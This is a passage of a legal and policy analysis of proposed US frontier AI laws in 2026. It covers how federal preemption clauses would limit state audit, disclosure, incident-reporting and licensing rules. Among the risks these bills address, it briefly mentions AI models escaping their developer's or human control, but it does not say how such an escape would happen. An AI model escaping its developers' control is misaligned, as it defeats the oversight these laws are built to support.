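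Section 9 of the July bill has no expiry date but is narrower. States may not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing related to those risks, and reporting safety incidents to a government. States can still protect minors by law, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and control how they buy and use AI themselves.

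They also keep generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers. Just Security compares this kind of exemption to a test from religious freedom cases, in which judges ask whether a law singles out religious conduct, and warns that courts may apply it in ways legislators did not expect. California's suit against OpenAI should pass the test because the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws do not single out AI. But the July bill drops the June draft's explicit protection for common-law remedies, which would have made this clearer.

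### Five state measures under each clause

The June draft would have displaced most of California's SB 53. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. California might have kept its rules on reporting incidents with models already in use, because those incidents happen after deployment. Section 9 covers SB 53's frameworks, model reports and incident reports, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it applies to laws already in force.

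SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive section 9, because it governs how companies treat employees rather than what companies disclose. California employees would need it, since the July bill omits the whistleblower section that the June draft contained.

The Illinois audit would probably have been unenforceable under the June draft, because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and much of a framework concerns what happens before release. Section 9 covers the audit directly, but the July bill replaces it with a very similar yearly audit.

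Under the June draft, a state license to train a model would clearly have regulated development. A license to release one would probably also have been preempted, even though California could have defended it as a rule on deployment. The draft's definition of development included deciding beforehand whether a model was safe enough to deploy, and a licensing authority takes over that decision.

The July bill deals with licensing in section 9(a)(2)(C), under the heading of outside auditing. The section covers any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. It also covers requirements to give outsiders access to a model, its training data or its test results for an assessment. A state could not license frontier models or compel developers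 to let state testers examine them.

The state's one textual argument would be that the auditing provision concerns assessments by a "person" other than the developer, and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes governments. The argument would probably fail, because governments commonly require registration and approval.

Suppose a state bans the release of any frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers need no approval to release a model, but the state attorney general sues those that break the law. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition. Such a ban appears to fall outside all three areas in section 9, because it restricts what developers do without requiring any disclosure, outside assessment or incident report.

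A developer would point out that the auditing area includes outside assessment of "compliance" with rules on releasing models, and that a state cannot enforce a ban without assessing compliance. If that argument held, section 9 would bar nearly every state safety rule, since every rule needs enforcement, and Congress would have had little reason to list three areas. The developer might also cite the exemption for state rules on AI use, which applies only if those rules impose no duties on developers about releasing models. That condition limits the exemption but does not create a separate prohibition.

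Implied preemption is a more serious threat to the ban. The developer could argue that Congress had created a temporary, reviewable power to halt models and that a permanent state ban would interfere with that design. The state would answer that the bill makes emergency orders exclusive only among federal officials. If the Secretary had not acted on a model, the case would resemble *Sprietsma*, in which the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards left room for state law. The state's position would be weaker if the Secretary had lifted an order after determining in writing that the model no longer posed an imminent danger.

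A state would find even a valid ban hard to enforce, because it could not require the disclosures or access that would help it find a dangerous model. It would depend on its ordinary investigative powers and on federal reports, which state attorneys general could sign up to receive.

It is harder to predict whether the ban would survive under the June draft. The draft preserved state rules on deployment, and a developer could comply with the ban by withholding a model or adding safeguards around it. But if only retraining could make a model safe, a court following *Harris* might treat the ban as a rule about development.

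A state might require companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the June draft would more easily spare laws on how companies offer chatbots than laws that require changes to training or design. Such a law could fall into either group, depending on whether companies could comply by adding a filter after training. Section 9 removes this uncertainty by exempting laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI.

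| State measure | Could the state enforce it under the June draft? | Could it under section 9 of the July bill? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties | Mostly not, for three years | Probably not, but "new" leaves doubt |
| Illinois audit | Probably not, for three years | Probably not, but "new" leaves doubt |
| License to release a frontier model | Probably not, for three years | No |
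| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Uncertain | Probably, unless a court finds implied preemption |
| Chatbot law for minors | Yes, unless it requires changes to training | Yes |

### What counts as a new obligation

California could argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations because it took effect before Congress acted. It could add that the June draft barred states from keeping existing laws "in effect" and that the sponsors dropped those words in July.

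The sponsors plainly did not intend this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws section 9 targets. The bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which fits a clause that covers laws already in force. But this wording is not conclusive, since a state could also try to enforce a law it passed later.

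"New" could instead mean "additional to federal law." States could then keep duties that match the federal ones, much as *Lohr* and *Riegel* allowed lawsuits over conduct that already violated a federal rule. Companies would still argue that having to send an incident report to California as well as to Washington is an additional duty.

A summary from a sponsor's office is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant. Judges would start with the statute's wording, and Adkins and colleagues note that since 2016 courts have applied no presumption in the states' favor when reading express preemption clauses. As written, the bill leaves unclear whether "new" covers the three laws its sponsors most wanted to displace, though it would clearly cover a future state license. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new" or naming a date.

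### How closely section 9 matches the federal duties

Under one-to-one preemption, a federal law overrides state laws only on subjects where it imposes its own duties. Bullock called this a "very reasonable compromise" and thought most of the AI safety community would have supported the June draft, or at least stayed neutral, if it had clearly worked that way.

According to Roll Call, the office of Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as part of another on watermarks. The draft imposed no equivalent duty to publish training data. Bullock listed several more laws at risk, including Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect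 at least as much as it preempts."

Section 9 comes much closer. Trahan's office says it matches preemption to the functions the bill takes on, and the three areas do correspond to federal duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive, because it has no particular connection to catastrophic risk.

The largest mismatch is in licensing. Section 9 bars states from requiring approval before a model is released, while the federal government would license auditors but not models. The emergency orders are only a partial substitute because they apply only to imminent dangers that officials know about.

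Section 9 also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It applies to developers of every size and to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," whether or not they are catastrophic. It might block a state rule requiring the developer of a hospital's diagnostic software to report patient injuries, even though the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. The exemption for rules on AI use would let the state regulate the hospital but not the developer. ARI has warned that the clause could block laws protecting patients and consumers in this way.

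The mismatch could also grow. The Under Secretary can raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds for federal duties. If better methods let smaller companies build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal rules to them. Raising the thresholds would release companies from federal duties without giving the states clear authority to regulate them.

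### Federal capacity and future state laws

Bullock disagrees with the many people who thought the June draft's safety rules would add little because three states already had similar ones. Within ten years, and possibly within two, Bullock argues, AI may create national security problems that require serious regulation. Only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority for that work, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, so Bullock wants it to start now.

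Bullock's argument relies heavily on rulemaking. Illinois requires competent auditors and generally accepted auditing standards, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define them. Since AI companies pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. A federal agency could write conflict-of-interest rules, revoke the licenses of lax auditors, and set a minimum standard for safety frameworks. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and generally. California has no realistic way to make it publish a better one.

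The results would depend heavily on who ran the program. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the July bill, the Secretary would also decide whether to issue emergency orders. Bullock responds that a future government under more pressure to act would at least have the legal authority it needed.

This is a strong case for a federal program, but the program would not need preemption to work. The Commerce Department could license auditors and write detailed rules while Illinois kept its own audit law, though some work would be duplicated. Preemption was a political concession. Trahan accepted it in broad form, and in return Obernolte accepted federal duties that he might otherwise have resisted.

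Bullock thought the June draft gave up too much state authority for the federal oversight it offered. He called it "net-negative," mainly because it would have blocked laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As AI models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, legislatures may accept rules that were politically unrealistic in 2026. States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress blocked the states and then failed to update its own law, a 2026 framework could end up governing much more dangerous models.

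The draft's three-year limit partly addresses this objection, although Congress could have extended it. A defender of the draft could also cite CSIS's finding that demanding state bills have usually failed, but that record is weak evidence of what legislatures would do after a serious accident.

Bullock viewed the July bill much more favorably. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes him calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he still saw flaws. The narrower clause is closer to Bullock's advice in *AI Federalism* (2025), where he warned against trying to divide authority over AI all at once.

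The July bill lets states legislate on subjects outside its three areas, but within those areas it replaces the June draft's three-year ban with a permanent one. A state that wanted to license frontier models in 2031 would have been better off under the June draft, provided Congress let the ban expire.

### Preemption before audits

Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but several federal duties would begin later. The government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. Very large developers would have a year from when the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO able to take on work.

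That last deadline depends on when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write licensing rules and licensed an IVO the same day, the largest developers would have about 18 months from enactment to hire one. If the first license came three years late, so would the assessments. ARI expects the market for private auditors to take years to develop, while states lose their powers immediately and permanently.

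ARI's objection applies more strongly to IVO assessments than to ordinary audits. The Illinois audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, so a federal law enacted at the end of 2026 would require compliance audits at about the same time. The gap would come sooner for the frameworks and incident reports that California already requires under SB 53. If section 9 displaced those requirements, developers could go up to a year without a binding duty to maintain a published framework and up to six months without an official channel for reporting incidents. Congress left a similar gap when it displaced Vermont's food-labeling law. The July bill covers part of this period, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day and developers would have to publish reports on new models.

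Obernolte and Trahan defend preemption mainly as a way to give the whole country the same protection. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI risks "don't stop at state lines," because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan says a single standard would protect the public without slowing innovation. Their co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, presents the July bill as proof that the sponsors listened to criticism of the draft.

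None of the statements in that release explains why preemption should start before the federal duties do. Early preemption could spare companies from building compliance systems for state rules that are about to disappear, but the developers covered by SB 53 have already built theirs because that law is in force. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the July bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, which would delay a single national standard but still produce one.

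### Section 9 with nothing but testing access

Section 9 would still apply if Congress removed the federal duties that accompany it. It defines its three areas itself and does not depend on any federal framework, audit or emergency power being in force. Suppose Congress kept section 9 but replaced the rest of the July bill with the 30-day testing law. The table assumes that section 9 displaces existing state laws, as its sponsors intend.

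| Safeguard | State laws already passed | July bill | 30-day testing law with section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required, with federal minimum standards | Not required |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly, plus regular IVO assessments of the largest developers | Not required |
| Federal testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory |
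| Power to halt a dangerous release | None specific to frontier models | Commerce Department, if the danger is imminent | None |
| State freedom to adopt a license | Yes | No | No |

The only gain in the last column is compulsory federal testing, which could be valuable because officials might find dangers that a company's own staff or auditors had missed. But when the testers in the example found the danger on day 20, they could only warn the developer. Under the July bill, the Secretary could serve a provisional order before the release on day 31. Under the testing law, a state could not require its own approval, and section 9(a)(2)(C) would stop it from demanding access to the model to check the federal finding.

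The state would keep its laws on negligence and nuisance, its protections for minors and its rules for businesses that use AI. It might also be able to enforce a plain ban on dangerous releases, if it could find out that a model was dangerous. State attorneys general would lose the power the July bill gives them to sue developers for breaking the federal disclosure and audit rules, because no such rules would exist.

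Something similar could happen under the July bill even if Congress never amended it. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the largest developers would never have to get an assessment of whether their safeguards were adequate, and states still could not require one. Congress could prevent this by barring state rules in each area only while the matching federal duty was in force, a protection similar to the deadline on the chemical pause.

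## Senate, company and minimum-standard proposals in autumn 2026

The July FRONTIER Act would have states give up some authority over frontier models in exchange for federal duties and an emergency power to halt a model. In the autumn, Senate negotiators and Anthropic each worked on a version of that exchange. Several House members instead proposed laws that would let states set stricter rules than the federal government's. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. All of them included some federal power to stop a dangerous model, which an access-only testing law would lack.

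### The Senate negotiators' draft

Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the 2025 moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text, so reports of the terms rely on anonymous Senate aides and others involved. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

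The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how broad this power should be.

In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of somebody using an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons. The Senate draft would restrict states by listing dangers, whereas the FRONTIER Act lists kinds of duty that states may not impose, such as audits. Under the Senate draft, a state could impose any requirement, even a license, for a danger that was not on the list.

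Much would then depend on which dangers Congress listed. Cruz described the bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted federal tests to cover sophisticated cyberattacks as well. If Congress left cyberattacks out, a state could still refuse a license to the model in the 30-day example because it helps people attack power grids. If Congress included them, the state might lose every rule aimed at that danger, even a plain ban on dangerous releases, which the FRONTIER Act would probably have allowed. Under California's SB 53, developers could still have to report to the state on models that escape human control but no longer on models that help build weapons.

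The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described as the main fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. If senators agreed on compulsory testing and preemption but not on the power to block models, they might pass only the parts they agreed on, and the result would be an access-only law that nobody had proposed. That law might also include the duty of care, but the duty would protect people only as well as the government enforced it.

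Negotiators did not reach that compromise. Cruz had canceled a markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill, before the August recess. In September, Gold still considered the Senate bill the most likely vehicle for action that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

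### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft uses these limits to decide when anyone may intervene, whereas California uses similar ones to decide what developers must disclose.

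*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public.

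In the 30-day example, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order in the 11 days between the testers' discovery and the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to use that time to write a petition and convince a judge who knows nothing about the model. Federal judges can act within days in an emergency, so a ruling could come before the release. But the developer would know far more about the model than the government's lawyers, and any doubt would favor release.

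Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft directs judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. The criticism is partly fair, because an explicit instruction to consider the developer's losses could decide a close case in the developer's favor, even after the government had proved a risk of mass death or huge damage. But since the government must prove that risk to win, a judge could hardly ignore the harm of failing to block the model.

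Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw two models. LawAI, which favors federal regulation, called that response ad hoc and possibly unlawful, and objected that the company got no due process. A court hearing would protect developers from an administration that wanted to punish them for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act tries to solve the same problem by letting the government act first and giving the developer a hearing soon after, which is a better order when the danger is imminent.

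The draft mostly follows the FRONTIER Act on state law, overriding state rules in the same three areas and leaving those on child safety and civil rights in place. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, a critical article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

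This would close the main opening the FRONTIER Act leaves to states. A state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases would probably be void, because a state could enforce it only by getting a court to stop the release. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed a month later, might also be vulnerable, because OpenAI could argue that the order the state wants would restrict a model on forbidden grounds. Claims for damages after an accident look safer, since they do not suspend anything. Calvin thought the draft would probably make court orders restricting frontier models harder to get than they are now.

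The Commerce Department also could not strengthen the rules later, because the draft would not let it set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would register with the department, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluated, provided the payment did not depend on the result. With states preempted as well, only Congress could require more. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

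The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and provisions for containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended it in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

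### What company leaders asked for next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It included mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

A federal law would add most to what states can do if it regulated AI training. A state that tried to license training in another state would invite a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause and would have no practical way to inspect a data center there. Congress could therefore take charge of training without taking much power from the states. The states would lose considerably more power if Congress attached a clause like the one in Anthropic's October draft, which also covers what companies disclose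 and whether a state court can stop a release.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government procurement. In a marked-up copy of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these requirements depend on methods that do not exist yet. If a federal law preempted state rules on the day it passed, states would therefore have to drop audits and reports that companies already know how to produce while the federal government worked out how to conduct better ones.

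### Proposals that leave stronger state laws in force

On November 19, two House proposals took the opposite approach to state law. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, followed by a discussion draft on December 2.

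Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare these two with the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from the California Democrat Adam Schiff. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs to assess developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
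- The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but adds licensing, so a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

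In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her support is notable because a Utah frontier AI bill was among those that stalled or changed after White House pressure that spring.

Delays in the federal program would do less harm if federal law set only a minimum standard. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. If the law also preempted state rules immediately, it would create the same kind of gap as the July FRONTIER Act, but a longer one. Under a minimum standard, SB 53 would stay in force during the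 delay, and the Illinois audits would start on schedule.

When a federal law is only a floor, states can also add requirements it lacks. The revised FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards would matter much more if states could not write their own.

The revision has already reduced Republican sponsorship. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan says the two are still talking. The July bill had three Republicans among its first six sponsors, judging by the names in *Congress moves at tech pace*. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as the only bipartisan bill of the three.

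Any of these proposals that Congress doesn't pass in the next few weeks will expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control then. That should help sponsors who want a minimum standard, since their party would decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has called for a single federal standard, can veto whatever passes.

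The White House is also acting on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Such an order cannot override the Illinois audit law unless a federal statute gives it that effect.

### Six ways to write the clause

Congress has options besides a floor or a ceiling. The table shows six kinds of clause, each added to the same weak federal law, which gives testers 30 days of access and no power to block. Clauses with a delayed start, an end date or a waiver are assumed to work otherwise as full ceilings.

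| Clause | Closest example | What a state could still require | What a developer would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling | Federal law on labeling genetically engineered food | Only compliance with general law, such as negligence | 30 days of federal testing |
| One-to-one preemption | Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act, roughly | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and probably a license, but not access for the state's own tests | Federal testing and those state rules |
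| Preemption that starts when federal rules operate | AVERI's request for the July FRONTIER Act | Anything until federal testing begins, then only compliance with general law | State rules first, then federal testing |
| Preemption with an end date | The June 2026 House draft, which would have lasted three years | Only compliance with general law until the end date, then anything | Federal testing first, then possibly state rules |
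| Waiver for stronger states | California's car emission standards | Stricter rules, including a license, if the federal government agrees | Federal testing and any state rules that get a waiver |
| Floor | The SAFE AI Act | Stricter rules, including a license | Federal testing and the rules of every state that has them |

One-to-one preemption blocks fewer state rules when the federal law imposes fewer duties. If Congress removed the audit duty from a bill, states would keep theirs, so companies that wanted broad preemption would have to accept broad federal duties. This is the most useful protection if Congress insists on some preemption, but its effect depends on how the clause describes each subject. If Congress preempted state rules on "access for testing", a state could still license models based on documents that developers submitted. A clause preempting rules on "safety before release"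 would void that license, even though the federal government did not license models itself.

Delaying the start of preemption prevents a gap like the one after Vermont lost its food-labeling law, but it doesn't help if the federal rule arrives on time and is too weak. The testing law could be ready within months, and the states would then permanently lose their licensing requirements.

An end date gives Congress a reason to return to the subject, because companies that want to keep a single national rule must ask for it again. But states have to wait three years whatever happens in the meantime, which is a long time in AI. State legislators may also be slow to prepare laws they can't enforce yet, so the protection might not return as soon as the clause expires.

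A waiver leaves the decision with the federal government, which may have written the weak rule the state is trying to improve on. Congress could reduce that problem by having applications approved automatically after a deadline, as it did for some state chemical rules.

Congress could combine several of these limits in a preemption clause that covered only subjects with a matching federal duty, began when that duty began and expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would get a single rule on each subject where the federal government had written one. They would have less certainty than under a permanent ceiling, so a company might prefer the ceiling even if its federal duties were the same.

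### Problems with a floor

The best argument against a federal minimum standard that states can exceed is the cost of complying with different state laws. The three current state laws provide little evidence about that cost because they are so similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

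Licensing could burden developers much more. Suppose three states each licensed frontier models, and their reviews took 30, 60 and 90 days. A developer that wanted to release one version nationwide would wait 90 days if it could apply to all three at once. If the state with the 60-day review demanded a change to the model, the other two might have to restart their reviews.

A developer could avoid delaying other states by releasing the model there first, as companies already do with products that one country has not approved. But this would weaken the license, because people could still misuse the model from another state. Even with a federal minimum standard, a state license would protect people best when it holds up a release everywhere, which is also when it imposes most on other states.

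Courts may also disagree about which state laws a federal minimum standard protects. If a clause saved only "stronger" state laws, judges would have to decide which rule is stronger, even though the rules may serve different goals. For example, a state might make developers publish their full test results, while federal law kept parts of them secret so that attackers could not use them. The state rule would be stronger on transparency but arguably weaker on security. A clause that saved any additional state requirement, unless a developer could not obey both laws, would leave less room for dispute.

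Even then, a developer could argue that federal law implicitly preempts the state's rules, as Honda did successfully in *Geier* despite a savings clause. Congress could make a floor harder to get around than that clause by stating that it protects state regulation as well as lawsuits, and that stricter state rules do not conflict with the Act's purposes. But Congress could not save a state law that made it impossible to obey federal law. If the Commerce Secretary ordered a developer to install a security fix in a deployed model within 24 hours, and a state prohibited any change to a licensed model without a new review, the developer could not obey both and the state rule would be preempted.

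Stronger federal laws create more conflicts of this kind. The SAFE AI Act would produce federal standards, test results and decisions about particular models. A developer might use any of these to argue that the federal government had settled the matter. The Act therefore needs a clear savings clause more than a weak testing law would.

### Giving up state authority for a federal veto

Under the opposing proposal, states would give up their authority and the federal government would gain the power to block a model. As of late 2026, none of the three frontier laws lets a state stop a release, so states would give up less than it seems. They would trade a power they might adopt one day for a federal power that would apply immediately and nationwide.

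The federal government is also better placed to use it, because the national laboratories can test models with classified information about weapons. The administration has already intervened informally. As well as restricting Anthropic's models in June, it asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A statute could replace such requests with a known standard and a right to a hearing.

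Some invented numbers help to show what the exchange depends on. Let *f* be the chance that federal officials would stop a dangerous model and *s* the chance that a state with a license would keep it out of that state. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). Suppose *f* is 60% and *s* is 30%:

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the dangerous model in that state |
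|---|---|
| State license, no federal law | 30% |
| Federal power to block, no state license | 60% |
| Federal power to block with a floor | 72% |
| Access-only testing with a ceiling | 0%, unless the developer holds the model back itself |

With these numbers, the exchange doubles the protection in the state with the license and helps every other state even more. A floor protects people better still, but it also makes mistaken refusals more likely. If each of the two authorities had a 10% chance of blocking a safe model, a developer would face a 19% chance of being blocked by at least one. A second authority would also add less protection if the state relied on the federal testers' results, since both would then miss the same dangers.

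The exchange is bad if *f* is low, and *f* can change much faster than a statute. An administration that distrusted AI regulation could leave the power unused for years while the preemption clause still bound the states. *f* can also fall during drafting. Anthropic's draft made a federal order harder to get than the July FRONTIER Act did, and it took more power from the states. Bargaining could reduce *f* to zero, leaving a testing law that provides only access but still limits what states can require.

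A power to block models is of little use if officials don't know which ones are dangerous. State rules on incident reports and audits produce some of that information. If a federal law displaced those rules without imposing similar federal duties, the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on whatever testers noticed in 30 days.

The November proposals show that a federal veto does not legally require preemption, though it may be politically necessary. If enough Republicans will vote for a veto only with preemption attached, the alternative may be no federal veto. Sponsors could then offer narrower preemption that applies to federal decisions on individual models rather than to whole subjects. States could not refuse a model that federal officials had examined and formally cleared, but they could act on any model the officials had not ruled on. Developers would then have a reason to want a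 federal review thorough enough to produce a decision, and states could still act if an administration did not use its powers.
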